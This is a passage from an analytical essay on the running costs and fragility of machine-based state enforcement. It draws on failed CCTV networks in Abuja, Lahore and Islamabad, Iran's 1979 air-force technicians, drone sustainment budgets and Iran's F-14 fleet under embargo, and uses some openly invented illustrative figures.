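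Thieves then took the cables, batteries and solar panels. Reporters from ICIR, a Nigerian investigative newsroom, claimed that the Abuja cameras had never worked. The government announced plans to revive the system in 2018 and again in 2023, but in 2025 a lawmaker complained that the cameras still weren't working, according to allAfrica's *Reps Probe $460m Abuja CCTV Project Funded By China Loan*. By the end of 2020 Nigeria had paid the bank about $181 million in principal and interest for a network in which almost nothing worked.

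A fiscal crisis didn't cause this. Nigeria depended on oil revenue, and oil sold for more than $100 a barrel in 2013. The government had treated the network as a one-off purchase and never properly funded its running costs. The police don't seem to have replaced it with much. A lawyer quoted in BusinessDay says Nigeria still has no national database of arrests, so suspects can avoid detection by crossing a state line.

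Lahore is a more useful test because a missed payment there led directly to the breakdown. The provincial government of Punjab bought about 8,000 cameras as part of a Rs17 billion project, which included a Rs12 billion (about $100 million) contract with Huawei, according to Digital Rights Monitor. On 1 December 2019 Huawei stopped maintaining the cameras because its payment was late. Six weeks later half of them were offline, officials told Dawn (*Half of Lahore no more on Safe City radar*, 2020). The province had approved Rs266 million for Huawei, or 1.6% of the project's cost, but hadn't released it. Officials blamed a feud between the police and the civil service over who controlled the network, while the finance secretary said his department had been generous. Huawei "often stops working" when payments are late, an official told Lok Sujag (*A blurred image*).

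The network then stayed partly broken for years. In March 2020 about 2,000 cameras were out, and an official said the foreign contractor had raised its maintenance charges by 300% (Ilyas 2020, *Lahore’s safe city scheme partially blinded by technical glitches*). By September 2022, 2,500 were out, a third of the total. The facial-recognition cameras, the most advanced, had done worst, with almost none of the 1,000 working, Dawn reported. When a bomb exploded in the Anarkali market in January 2022, a privately owned camera recorded a suspect leaving. Power cuts had disconnected some of the official cameras that weren't already broken (The Friday Times, *Anarkali blast suspect remained uncaught because Safe City cameras were offline*).

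In response, the Lahore police identified 137,000 locations with private cameras and began negotiating for access. They also lost income, because the system that issued automatic traffic fines had almost stopped.

Huawei agreed to repair the network in 2023. That July, Dawn reported that the company had imported the parts for 2,000 cameras and that the head of the Safe Cities Authority said the contractor had to bear the cost. Pakistan was closer to default in early 2023 than when the cameras first failed, so the outage doesn't track the state's finances well. *Integrated surveillance reaches all districts* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Punjab had extended an integrated network to all 41 of its districts by August 2026. But the repairs in Lahore may not have lasted, because a year earlier the High Court had ordered the authorities to get a large number of cameras working (Yasif,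 *LHC orders fix of Safe City cameras*, 2025).

Islamabad's camera network recovered sooner. A 20-year loan from China Eximbank at 2% interest financed a $124.7 million contract with Huawei for 1,950 cameras, and the system opened in 2016, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 850 million government concessional loan*. Huawei was responsible for maintenance until May 2019. That month an official told senators that 200 cameras were out of order, Dawn reported. In July, police sources put the number at 850 out of 1,896, or 45%, according to Chaudhry (2019), *850 out of 1,896 Safe City cameras out of order*. The official's figure was probably too low, since a report had counted 300 broken cameras the previous December. A police spokesman said upkeep cost $5.7 million a year, less than 5% of the contract price, and the project wasn't getting the money, according to Arab News' *Islamabad’s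 multi-million-dollar ‘Safe City Project’ fails to deliver results*.

Here the police fell back on manpower. Chaudhry reports that they quadrupled the number of barricades and put them up in streets and markets, although planners had promised that cameras would make checkpoints unnecessary.

By November 2021, however, 95% of Islamabad's cameras were working. Agreements with China Eximbank had by then suspended Pakistan's payments on the loan for these cameras for more than a year. This makes Islamabad the closest case to a surveillance network that kept running through a fiscal squeeze. The squeeze was fairly mild, because the lender had agreed to wait and the government was still paying its police. But by October 2023, the software couldn't support 850 newer cameras and more than 50 technical posts were vacant. When a thief stole a camera near a police station, the Safe City Authority took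 more than two weeks to notice, according to Dawn's *Islamabad’s Safe City Authority bleeding cash* (2023).

### Why no government fell

None of these failures seems to have weakened a ruler. President Goodluck Jonathan of Nigeria lost the 2015 election a year after his network stopped working, but he had much bigger problems, including Boko Haram's seizure of territory in the north-east. Punjab's government changed more than once in 2022 while its cameras were broken, but the political manoeuvres behind those changes had nothing to do with the cameras. Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, lost a vote of no confidence in April 2022, a few months after nearly all of the capital's cameras were working again.

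The obvious explanation is that people were still doing the enforcing. Police officers in Lahore and Islamabad kept coming to work when the screens went blank, and they could put up barricades or borrow a shopkeeper's footage. The cameras may also never have done much. AidData cites senior Islamabad officers who said in 2022 that the system hadn't prevented a single crime, although other officials credited it with solving car thefts. It may also have mattered that the Huawei engineers who stopped work were unarmed.

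An outage would be more dangerous to a ruler who had dismissed guards or dropped allies because he trusted the machines. There is some evidence that rulers drop allies. Martínez Pérez (2026), in *When Algorithms Replace Parties*, followed 65 authoritarian regimes from 2000 to 2023 and found that adopting AI surveillance was correlated with smaller ruling coalitions, as Roff's argument would predict. But a ruler who is purging his allies might also buy cameras at the same time, and the data track which regimes adopted the technology, not whether it worked. If surveillance does lead rulers to shrink their coalitions, they would have fewer people to turn to in an outage than Punjab's ministers had.

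## Who still has to be paid when machines do the enforcing?

Lahore's police cameras began to fail once Huawei's engineers stopped work. A ruler who used machines for enforcement would depend on engineers like these and on several other groups, all of whom would expect wages.

### The people a machine force keeps

Operators steer the drones and robots or approve the machines' planned actions, so if they walk out, most machines stop the same day. Armourers load the weapons and tear gas, and supply workers bring fuel and charged batteries. A strike by either group would ground most drones within hours. A mechanics' strike would take longer to have an effect, because machines break down one at a time. The need for programmers may not be obvious until a fault spreads through the fleet or protesters find a way to fool the software. Power workers keep the control rooms and charging stations running.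 Someone also has to guard all these people, and the guards need wages and weapons.

Machines that choose their own targets would leave most of these jobs in place. In the early 2010s the novelist Daniel Suarez gave a talk warning that robots able to kill without a human decision would concentrate power in a few hands. In an online forum debate about the talk, one sceptic distinguished lethal autonomy, where a machine decides whether to fire, from operational autonomy, where it needs nobody to fuel, load or launch it, or to decide where to send it. He argued that weapons with lethal autonomy already existed, but that an army with operational autonomy was probably at least twenty years away.

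His evidence was that an F-16 fighter jet needed about 100 people, while the Predator, an American surveillance and attack drone, needed 168 and the Reaper, a larger attack drone, needed 180. One participant guessed that drones needed more staff partly because several people shared the flying and others analysed the recordings.

Another participant noticed that the two figures covered different lengths of flight. The US Air Force needed 168 people to keep one Predator aloft for 24 hours, whereas the F-16's staff of fewer than 100 supported a single mission, which probably lasted no more than three or four hours. On those numbers, the Predator needed 7 people per flight hour and the F-16 roughly 25 to 33. This comparison probably overstates the Predator's advantage, because the same ground crew can launch an F-16 more than once a day. At three missions a day, the F-16 would need only about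 8 to 11 people per flight hour.

Which staffing ratio matters more depends on the job. For a ruler who wants to watch his capital all year, it is people per flight hour. If crowds gather in twenty cities on the same evening, he needs many machines in the air at once, so people per machine matters more.

Newer and smaller machines need far fewer people each. The assault near Lyptsi took two or three people per machine, and Skydio's demonstration took one for every four drones, though that figure includes only the people at the controls. But the Lyptsi machines fought only briefly, and keeping the same number in action around the clock would take several shifts.

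### Cheaper to pay, harder to replace

Suppose, using invented figures, that a ruler replaces 100,000 enforcers with machines and a staff of 5,000, who each earn four times an enforcer's wage. The new payroll equals 20,000 enforcers' wages, one fifth of what he used to pay. If a slump left him with a quarter of his old wage budget, he could still pay everyone on time, though he would also have to pay to keep the machines running.

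A cut that large looks optimistic. At three people per machine, 5,000 staff could run about 1,700 machines, and each machine would have to do the work of 60 enforcers. At Skydio's ratio of four drones per pilot, the same 5,000 people could fly 20,000 drones, and each drone would need to replace only five enforcers, but all the staff would be pilots and nobody would be left to do repairs.

A smaller staff is also easier to watch, as the commenter on Duck of Minerva argued about remote operators, and the commenter added that operators could be less willing to sacrifice themselves than the people they replace. An operator can work from an office and doesn't need the courage or commitment a riot policeman needs to face a crowd. This widens the pool of recruits, so the ruler could replace a striking operator fairly easily.

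The same isn't true of the few people who understand how the whole system works. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 maintain the control software, and nothing flies without them. If they demanded and got ten times their salaries, the payroll would rise by 3,600 old wages, or 18%. A ruler could probably find that money even in a bad year. But other groups might then make the same demand, as they did in Ivory Coast. If all 5,000 staff won the same raise, the payroll would reach 200,000 old wages, twice the cost of the original force.

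Specialists who refuse an order on principle are a bigger problem. If a hundred men in a force of 100,000 won't fire on a crowd, their commander can send others, but a hundred programmers who refuse could stop the whole operation, and perhaps no raise would change their minds.

The ruler's best defence is probably to have spare specialists. Suppose the force depends on ten teams of 100, and each team has a 95% chance of staying at work through a crisis. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If he trains a second team for every job, a job goes undone only when both of its teams leave, which has a 0.05², or 0.25%, chance of happening. The chance that all ten jobs get done rises to about 97.5%. The extra teams would bring the payroll to 24,000 old wages, still less than a quarter of the original.

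Real teams wouldn't decide independently, though, because they would share a pay office and some would have relatives in the same crowd. Late wages might drive away both teams in the same month, and the backup would then be worth much less than calculated here.

### The technicians who turned on the Shah

Specialists abandoned a ruler in Iran in 1979. Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi had built an air force of about 100,000 people and 459 combat aircraft, including some of the most advanced American fighters. Technicians called the Homafaran did much of the maintenance. Roberts (1996), in *Khomeini's Incorporation of the Iranian Military*, describes them as uniformed civilians on contracts who ranked between officers and non-commissioned officers.

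The Shah left the country on 16 January after a year of protests, leaving a civilian prime minister, Shahpur Bakhtiar, in charge. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the opposition, returned two weeks later. According to Frantzman's blog essay *The Iranian Air Force 1979-1982* (2005), many air force technicians were joining street demonstrations by 3 February. Frantzman quotes an earlier account that personnel at Doshan Tappeh, an air base outside Tehran, refused to arm or service aircraft that might attack demonstrators.

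Around 8 February, uniformed air force men saluted Khomeini. A newspaper put a photograph of the salute on its front page, which must have shown other soldiers that the armed forces were splitting. *The Air Force Salutes Their Leader*, a set of university course notes, treats the salute as a turning point, and Iran's air force later re-enacted it every year.

Fighting followed on 9 or 10 February, depending on the account. Soldiers fired on technicians who were demonstrating for Khomeini at Farahabad air base in Tehran, and reported deaths ranged from 20 to 70. The Imperial Guard, the Shah's best troops, had tanks and helicopters, but its poorly planned attack failed to dislodge the technicians and the officers, cadets and civilians who had joined them. Violence spread through the city. On 11 February the army declared itself neutral and returned to barracks, and Bakhtiar resigned.

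Roberts quotes another scholar who judged the Homafaran the most important military unit the revolutionaries won over. But he doesn't think they defeated an army of more than 400,000 by themselves. Many soldiers were already refusing to fire on protesters. The Shah, fearing a coup, had also forbidden the heads of the army, navy and air force to deal directly with one another, so they could barely coordinate without him.

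Unpaid wages don't explain the Homafaran technicians' defection. Roberts says they were well paid. In *The Crisis in Iran* (1979), Mansur, a former US official writing under a pen name, says the Shah had recently given the armed forces raises of a reported 30 to 56% to secure their loyalty. Army civil servants received similar raises, but Mansur doesn't say whether the technicians did.

The raises may have been worth little anyway. Time's *A grim week of strikes, slowdowns and lingering discontent* gave Iran's official inflation rate as 50%. If prices rose that much between pay settlements, a 30% raise left real pay about 13% lower than before, and a 56% raise left it only 4% higher.

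The technicians' one grievance about money was that they could have earned much more in private industry. The air force also made them stay after their contracts had expired, and officers and enlisted men treated them as outsiders. Their politics presumably mattered too. The army's conscripts earned very little and many also deserted, so wages are a poor guide to who defected.

The Homafaran are therefore weak evidence about what specialists do when a ruler stops paying them, but better evidence about whether a few armed loyalists can control a technical staff. The Imperial Guard was much stronger than the guards in the Duck of Minerva comment, and it still lost. But unlike the commenter's operators, the air force personnel had weapons and were in a friendly city. A ruler who learned from this would keep guns away from his technicians, which is difficult when their job includes loading guns.

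In Iran, too, unarmed workers had leverage. Jafari (2018) argues in *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran* that oil workers played a pivotal role in the revolution by striking between September 1978 and February 1979. The government tried to end the wider wave of strikes with money, and Time reported wage increases for government employees after a million of them had walked out. But strikers also demanded political reforms, an end to martial law and the release of political prisoners, and the oil strikes continued until the government fell.

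### Could threats replace wages?

In the forum debate, someone suggested that whoever controlled the killer robots could use them to force the maintenance staff to work. The sceptic replied that this was circular, because the ruler would need the mechanics to prepare the drones that would shoot them if they refused. The ruler could threaten them with drones from the next base, but that would start a civil war inside his own armed forces, and the sceptic saw no clear reason why that would go better with drones than with rifles.

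The other side answered that a tyrant could start with a few willing people, who would use a few drones to coerce a larger group into operating more, and so on. This argument depends on how many people the weapons can subdue for each person needed to run them, and better technology should keep raising that number. The argument seems right but incomplete, because the first group has to be willing. The ruler still has to pay or persuade them, and everyone coerced later has a reason to turn on him as soon as the first group wavers.

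Threats also work badly when the person making them can't judge the work. A guard who isn't a mechanic can see whether a mechanic has turned up, but not whether he has fitted a part properly. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Persian Cats*, an Iranian officer says that departing American technicians sabotaged 16 of Iran's long-range Phoenix missiles during the revolution. News reports at the time implied that they had ruined the entire stock. The Iranians eventually repaired all 16, but a ruler who distrusts his technicians may not know how many of his weapons still work.

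Holding the Homafaran past their contracts was a mild form of compulsion, and it helped turn them against the Shah. The revolutionary government treated the air force it inherited much more harshly, executing or dismissing many airmen. But when Iraq invaded in September 1980, the air force urgently needed its imprisoned pilots and technicians, and President Abolhassan Bani-Sadr had to persuade Khomeini to release them. Others who had deserted came back voluntarily to defend the country. A ruler using force against his own population couldn't count on such patriotism.

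In 1981 one of the freed pilots flew Bani-Sadr into exile. Frantzman writes that the government then grounded the air force, imprisoned 200 pilots and their crews, and set up a tribunal of clerics to authorise every flight. Pilots received only the minimum fuel for each mission. The air force practically ceased to function that summer, although a shortage of American spare parts also kept aircraft on the ground. These controls made another escape or a coup harder, but aircraft that need clerics' approval before every flight would be of little use to a ruler facing a sudden uprising.

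Iran couldn't quickly train replacements either. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, the air force failed to build a proper system for training technical specialists in the early years after the revolution. More than 25 years later, it was still struggling to make up for the retirement of experienced technicians and had pooled those who remained into central task forces. Pooling lets a few skilled people serve more bases, but a dispute with one task force can then affect every base it serves.

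Threats can probably keep people at routine jobs for a while, especially if they have families in the country and nowhere to flee. Threats seem much less likely to get careful work out of specialists for years. Even where threats worked, the ruler would still have to pay the guards and informers he relied on.

### What it would take to automate repair

Machines that could maintain themselves would remove the need for many of these people, but automation has usually created new jobs as it replaced old ones. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article about military AI, gives the example of the car, which replaced the horse-drawn carriage but needed roads, petrol stations and repair shops. Computers likewise needed people to design applications, build infrastructure and fix faults.

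The article revisits an argument by computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. Parnas observed that military software became reliable only because people corrected it in the field. Helicopters carried programmers to Navy ships, and debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. The missile shield would have been used in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes, too short for anyone to correct its software. No one could test it realistically beforehand either, because an enemy might change his weapons on the day.

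A police force is an easier case. It uses its machines every day, so many faults would appear long before a crisis, and an uprising usually lasts for weeks, which leaves time to fix others. Parnas was also judging the software methods of the 1980s, and AI systems can now write and correct a good deal of code. Programmers might therefore be easier to replace than mechanics. But protesters can change their behaviour overnight, and a ruler who has dismissed his programmers would have to trust the AI to adapt the software with nobody checking its changes.

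Physical repair has more steps. A machine would have to find the fault, reach it, fetch the right part, fit it and test the result. The repair machines would need repair too, but this would take few extra robots. If one repair robot can look after 50 machines, including other repair robots, a fleet of 5,000 drones needs about 102 repair robots, 100 for the drones and two for the robots themselves (these figures are also invented).

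Unusual faults are a bigger problem. Suppose the fleet develops 100 faults a day and the robots can fix 95 of them. If each of the other five disables a drone, the ruler would lose 500 drones, a tenth of his fleet, in 100 days without human mechanics. He might be able to tolerate that through a short crisis, but not through several years without money.

The robots would also need parts, so a ruler could not do without paid workers entirely unless factories, mines and transport were automated too. Until then, he could need fewer mechanics by buying cheap drones and throwing away broken ones, but he would have to keep paying for replacements.

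## What does a machine force cost to run, and which bills can wait?

A ruler with a machine force has other bills besides replacing broken drones. How dangerous these bills are in a fiscal crisis depends on their size and on what happens if the ruler doesn't pay them. The time a ruler can put off paying ranges from less than a day to years, depending on the bill.

### How much of a human force's budget goes on wages

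Good figures on running costs are scarce. A World Bank blog post said that few people had studied what security budgets consist of. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Military Spending in IMF Fiscal Policy Advice* reports that the standard government finance statistics cover military spending in only a limited number of countries. Sustainable Security's *The Costs of Security Sector Reform* (2014) argues that people who rebuild armies and police forces in fragile states tend to put effectiveness and expediency ahead of affordability.

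In South Africa, a middle-income country, most of the military budget goes to pay. Defence minister Angie Motshekga, in *Defence and Military Veterans Dept Budget Vote 2026/27*, set a ceiling on pay of R37.7 billion out of a total budget of R57.6 billion, or 65%. The Parliament of South Africa's *SANDF Salary Bill Pressures Cannot Be Fixed Without Comprehensive Policy Rethink* reports that a parliamentary committee heard pay was taking about 70%. The planning framework allows 40% for pay, 30% for operating costs and 30% for capital spending such as new equipment. These figures don't cover the police.

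The committee complained that the salary bill was crowding out maintenance and new equipment. The Financial Mail (2026) reported that the air force flew roughly 10,000 to 12,000 hours a year in the mid-2010s but only about 6,900 in 2023/24, because shortages of spares and operating money had grounded much of the fleet. South Africa isn't in the kind of crisis that brings down rulers, but a force that has protected its wages for years at the expense of everything else has little left to cut when such a crisis comes.

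### What it costs to keep a drone in service

A drone's budget is very different. The MQ-9 Reaper cost the US Air Force about $24 million per aircraft to develop and buy, according to the US Department of Defense's *MQ-9 Reaper December 2019 SAR* (2019), an official cost report. Keeping one in service costs another $6 million a year, so within about four years the Air Force has spent as much on running it as on acquiring it. Over a planned life of 20 years, running costs come to about 83% of the total. (These figures are in 2008 dollars.)

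Only 26% of the running cost is pay for the operators, mechanics and other staff of the flying units. Maintenance takes 25%, engineering support and training another 24%, and the rest covers fuel, upgrades and overheads. Part of this non-payroll spending still goes to wages, because the Air Force pays the manufacturer, General Atomics, and Raytheon for repairs, software maintenance and technicians in the field. A ruler with a similar arrangement would have a smaller payroll partly because contractors would employ some of the people he depended on.

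Pay may be an even smaller share of other drones' running costs. For the Triton, a large naval surveillance drone, the Department of Defense's *MQ-4C Triton SAR* (2021) puts unit pay at 14% of running costs and maintenance at 58%. That estimate dates from 2016, well before the drone was ready for regular service. American wages are also high by world standards. If a poorer country paid its Reaper crews a fifth as much (an invented figure) and everything else cost the same, pay would be about 6% of the running cost.

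Operating and support costs, including pay, have historically made up about 70% of the lifetime cost of American weapons, according to *Weapon System Sustainment* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. These costs are also hard to predict. Of 36 weapon systems that the Department of Defense reviewed in 2023 and 2024, 14 had exceeded their estimates by at least 25% or 50%, depending on the estimate used. One common cause was keeping weapons in service longer than planned, which a ruler short of money would probably do too. Part of that increase may just reflect the extra years of use, but the ruler would still have to pay for them.

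A ruler could also spend the savings from automation on more automation. *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that remotely piloted surveillance aircraft have cost less and needed fewer people per flying hour than crewed ones. But American commanders wanted so much surveillance that the total number of personnel didn't fall.

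### Drones that aren't worth repairing

Purchase costs matter more when machines don't last long. The US Congressional Budget Office's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* compared the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, with the P-8, a crewed patrol aircraft. The drone cost 38% less per flying hour to run, but only 17% less with the purchase price included.

The drone was also cheaper to buy, at $239 million against $307 million, according to Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft* (2021), a blog post that quotes the detailed figures. But CBO expected the drones to have shorter lives, so their purchase price was spread over fewer flying hours. It worked out at $16,500 per flying hour for the RQ-4 and $12,400 for the P-8, which implies that each drone would fly about 14,500 hours and each P-8 nearly 25,000. Buying the aircraft was therefore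 47% of the drone's lifetime cost, compared with 29% for the P-8.

The purchase can make up a much higher share of the cost. CBO's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* estimates that a system to defend one military base against small drones would cost $74 million to install and $5 million a year to support, without any extra staff. Since the system would last only four or five years, the purchase would make up about three quarters or more of its total cost.

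Small attack drones are the extreme case. Russia and Ukraine produce millions of unmanned systems a year, as Steckler reports, most of them cheap drones that a pilot steers through a live video feed. Many of these can be used only once, so the running cost is the cost of replacing them. How long a drone lasts can matter more than its price. A fleet of 10,000 drones at $1,000 each (invented figures) would cost $10 million a year to replace if each drone lasted a year, and $120 million if each lasted a month. Police drones would probably last longer than those at the front because few protesters can jam them, although the crowd in Tirana brought down at least one.

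### How long a bill can wait

A ruler who can't pay every bill has to consider how soon he would notice the effect of not paying each one, who would feel it first, and whether he could pay it in money his own government prints.

Rulers can usually put off buying new machines the longest, because the old ones still work. Maintenance is more urgent. Half of Lahore's police cameras were offline six weeks after Huawei stopped maintaining them. Software fees could be the most urgent bill if the supplier can cut off access as soon as a payment is late.

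By that measure, wages are less urgent than they seem. Soldiers usually keep working for a while after a missed payday, and some members of Iran's Revolutionary Guard reportedly waited months for their pay. In effect, they give the ruler credit, which Huawei was unwilling to do in Lahore.

A ruler who pays his troops late angers armed people who could turn on him. If he cancels a drone order instead, the manufacturer can complain or sue but can't remove him by force. He might still lose an ally he needs if the factory is at home and its owner belongs to the winning coalition.

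Putting off a bill can also make it bigger. Early in the F-35 fighter programme, the United States bought jets with money it could have spent on repair facilities. Making enough of the jets ready to fly could now cost $13.7 billion over five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*. GAO also found that the US Army hadn't finished a software update for a remotely operated gun mount, although the update would save more than $130 million over about 30 years. A ruler who might be overthrown next month would probably accept costs like these.

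The F-35 also suggests that governments may put off the wrong bills. A machine force has an advantage in a crisis only if the ruler cancels purchases of new machines and keeps paying for upkeep. The F-35 programme bought aircraft before the means to repair them were in place, and Nigeria bought a camera network without properly funding its running costs. A ruler might well make the same mistake, because new equipment looks good on parade and somebody usually profits from the contract.

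### Two budgets in two crises

Suppose a human force and a machine force each cost 100 a year (all figures are invented). The human force spends 80 on wages and 20 on everything else. The machine force spends 15 on wages, 35 on parts, software and energy, and 50 on new machines. The table shows what each could still pay for in two crises.

| | Normal year | Funds fall by 40 | Plenty of local money, no hard currency |
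|---|---|---|---|
| **Human force** | **100** | **60** | **90** |
| Wages | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Everything else | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| **Machine force** | **100** | **60** | **25** |
| Wages | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Parts, software and energy | 35 | 35 | 10 |
| New machines | 50 | 10 | 0 |

In the first crisis, the ruler with a human force cuts everything except wages and still leaves a quarter of them unpaid. His police would also have no fuel or tear gas, so he would probably withhold even more wages to buy some. The ruler with a machine force cuts 40 from the 50 he had planned to spend on new machines. He pays all his staff and suppliers, and at first he loses nothing.

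The machine budget in this example is similar to real ones. Half of it goes to buying new machines, close to the purchase share of the Global Hawk's lifetime cost. The other half covers running costs, of which pay is 30%, compared with 26% for the Reaper.

A large budget for durable equipment protects the machine force here, and a human force can have the same protection if it spends enough on tanks or buildings. If South Africa kept to its planned split, it could lose 40% of its defence funds and still pay every soldier, although they would eventually run out of fuel. With 70% of the budget going to pay, the same loss would leave a seventh of the wage bill unpaid. Automation makes this protection more likely because a machine force has to keep buying machines, but a ruler can have it without robots.

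### Money the ruler can't print

The result changes in the second crisis in the table, a shortage of hard currency, partly because a ruler can print money to pay wages. Those wages buy less, but the loss doesn't fall only on the enforcers.

Suppose the country has 400 units of money in circulation. The ruler prints 40 more to fill the gap in his security budget, and prices rise in proportion, by 10%. The force again has 100 to spend, which buys about 9% less than before. Without the new money, it could have bought 40% less. Everyone else who holds cash or earns a fixed wage bears the rest of the loss, so the ruler has in effect taxed teachers and shopkeepers to pay the police.

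Paying with printed money gets harder each time, because people who expect inflation try to hold less of the currency, so the next round of printing pushes prices up further. A ruler can still protect his enforcers for a while by raising their pay before anyone else's.

A foreign supplier of drone parts is unlikely to accept the new notes. The ruler can use them to buy dollars from exporters, or force exporters to sell him dollars at an official rate, but neither method works if the country has stopped earning dollars. Automation may therefore replace a budget constraint, raising enough tax to pay soldiers, with a foreign-exchange constraint, exporting enough to pay for parts.

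The last column of the table assumes that half of the human force's non-wage spending is local, on items such as food and fuel. For the machine force, the only local bills are wages and 10 for electricity and other energy. Everything else, including all the new machines, must be paid for in hard currency.

The human force can then spend 90 and pay everyone, although the wages may lose value. The machine force can spend only 25, enough to pay its staff and charge its batteries. It has to use the spare parts it has in stock, and it can't pay for any software subscription it owes abroad. The ruler with the machine force was much safer in the first crisis, but in this one he would be better off with human enforcers.

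But a complete loss of hard currency is rare, and a security force needs only a small part of what a country earns abroad. The military imports that Reuters traced in Iran cost a small fraction of the country's oil earnings. A ruler who still has some export income can buy drone parts before food or medicine. The shortages may bring more people into the streets, but he would have working drones to send against them. The foreign-exchange constraint seems decisive only when exports nearly stop, as Iran's did in 2026, or when suppliers refuse to sell at any price.

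A ruler can also prepare for a fiscal crisis by buying spare parts in good years. A foreign government can freeze his bank account but not the parts he already holds, so parts may be a safer reserve than dollars. But batteries deteriorate in storage, and he can't stockpile access to a supplier's servers.

Making the machines at home would help the ruler much more, because he could then pay the factory in local money. But few countries could make every part. Steckler writes that even the United States lacks alternatives to the Chinese components it would need to mass-produce autonomous drones. Russia makes drones in huge numbers, but some contain processors from the American company Nvidia, obtained through grey-market suppliers. China is probably the main exception, since so many of the parts come from there. A poorer state that only assembled drones would still need hard currency for the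 electronics.

### When the machine force's bills can't wait either

Even in an ordinary slump, the machine force loses its advantage if its machines wear out quickly. Suppose the 50 it spends on new machines normally replaces a tenth of the fleet each year. If the ruler cancels 40 of that spending, he has 8% fewer machines by the end of the year. If the machines last only a year, he loses 80%. If they last about three years, he loses roughly a quarter, the same fraction of wages that goes unpaid in the human force. He would probably also fly his drones more during an uprising, so they would wear out sooner.

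A ruler can save on mechanics by buying cheap, expendable drones, but he then has to keep buying replacements. Expensive drones like the Reaper need a lot of upkeep but can last 20 years, so he can put off buying new ones for a while.

Subscriptions cause a different problem. Suppose 5 of the 35 for parts, software and energy goes to a subscription for software that every machine needs. The ruler would save a twentieth of his budget by not paying, but he could lose the use of the whole fleet. In an ordinary slump he would pay this bill first. The subscription becomes dangerous if he has no hard currency, or if the supplier realises how much he needs the software and raises the price.

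The ruler may also have bought his machines on credit. If the 50 is loan instalments on machines he already owns, he has no order to cancel and has to miss payments to save 40. But missing an instalment doesn't stop the machines from working. Islamabad's cameras kept running while the lender let Pakistan put off its payments. Debt may therefore be one of the easier bills to put off, provided the lender can't also stop the supply of parts. That would be a real worry with systems like Islamabad's, where a Chinese state-owned bank lends the money and a Chinese company does the repairs.

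Credit is probably more dangerous before a crisis, because it lets a ruler buy more machines than he can afford to run. A foreign bank might lend him the $24 million for a drone like the Reaper, to be repaid over 20 years, but he would still need another $6 million a year to keep the drone in service.

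## What happens to armed forces that cannot get spare parts?

A ruler who can't import spare parts has to maintain his machines with parts he has in stock, can smuggle in or can strip from other machines. Nobody has tried this with a police force made up of drones, but Iran, Iraq and Venezuela each did it with fighter aircraft for more than a decade. Fighters are a poor stand-in for patrol drones because they are far more complicated and may have to face another air force. But their history is much better documented, and it gives some idea of how a fleet shrinks without support and what a government can do to slow the decline.

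### How stripping some machines keeps others going

The cheapest remedy is cannibalisation, taking parts from some machines to keep others running. It works surprisingly well. Suppose a ruler has 100 identical drones, each with ten essential parts, and 5% of every kind of part fails each year (all figures are invented). If mechanics never move parts between drones, one failed part grounds a drone, so about 60 would still fly after one year (100 × 0.95¹⁰) and practically none after ten.

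If the mechanics swap parts freely, they have 95 working copies of each part after the first year, enough to assemble 95 drones. After ten years without new parts, they could still assemble about 60.

Swapping parts between machines works only if no part fails much faster than the rest. If 40% of the batteries failed each year, a fleet of 100 drones would have 60 flying after one year and about 8 after five, however many working motors were left. Swapping also requires skilled labour and machines of the same model.

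### Iran's F-14s after 1979

Iran received 79 F-14 Tomcats and ten years' worth of spare parts in the 1970s, according to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026). The F-14 was one of the world's most advanced fighters, and only the US Navy also flew it. The supply of parts ended after Iranian students seized the American embassy in November 1979 and President Jimmy Carter imposed sanctions.

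By May 1980 Iran's mechanics were stripping some F-14s for parts to repair others, according to the CIA's *Iran* (1980), a memorandum on the air force's decline. The new government had purged many pilots, and only three of those trained on the F-14 had finished the full combat course. The CIA predicted that few if any F-14s would be able to fly after the end of the year.

That prediction was badly wrong. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Iran had about a dozen F-14s back on patrol within days of fighting breaking out with Iraq in September. A few could probably still fly in early 2026.

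It is hard to say how many aircraft flew in between. Two CIA reports from 1984 give low figures. *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* counted aircraft in images of Iranian airfields, and *Iran's Air Force* was a broader assessment. Smithsonian Magazine, which draws heavily on interviews with Iranian pilots, gives higher figures. The National Interest's *Made in USA* (2019) cites an industry survey for a more recent count.

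| Date | Operational F-14s | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 1980 | 30 of 76 | CIA |
| December 1983 | 14–20 | CIA |
| July 1984 | 10–15 of 70 | CIA |
| 1984 | 40 | Smithsonian Magazine |
| 1986 | 25 | Smithsonian Magazine |
| 2019 | about 24 | The National Interest |
| Early 2026 | about 10 | Michigan Public |

The highest estimate for 1984 is around three times the lowest. The estimates may differ partly because they define "operational" differently. Iran reportedly flew 25 F-14s over Tehran in February 1985, but an aircraft can join a flypast without a working radar, and the CIA had reports that Iran flew some aircraft with systems out of order.

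The estimates also involve a lot of guesswork. The CIA's figure of 30 for September 1980 rests on an estimate that 40% of the fleet was ready. Its image analysts suspected that Iran had parked stripped aircraft near runways to make them look usable. They also found a slight rise in the number of working aircraft in late 1983 that they couldn't explain.

Iraq seems to have guessed too low as well. An Iranian pilot told Smithsonian Magazine that an Iraqi airman shot down by F-14s in February 1986 had told his interrogator that Iran had no working F-14s left. Confusion about Iran's F-14s has continued. Israel said it destroyed several on the ground in March 2026, but an analyst told Michigan Public that some of the targets were wooden decoys.

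### Why the Iranian fleet shrank

The embargo was only one cause, and at first it may not have been the main one. Under the Shah, more than 400 Iranian fighters of all types were operational. The CIA estimated that 233 were operational by September 1980, when the war with Iraq began. Iran still had American parts in stock then, and the CIA thought it was flying less partly because it feared using them up. The purges and the departure of foreign technicians probably caused much of this early decline.

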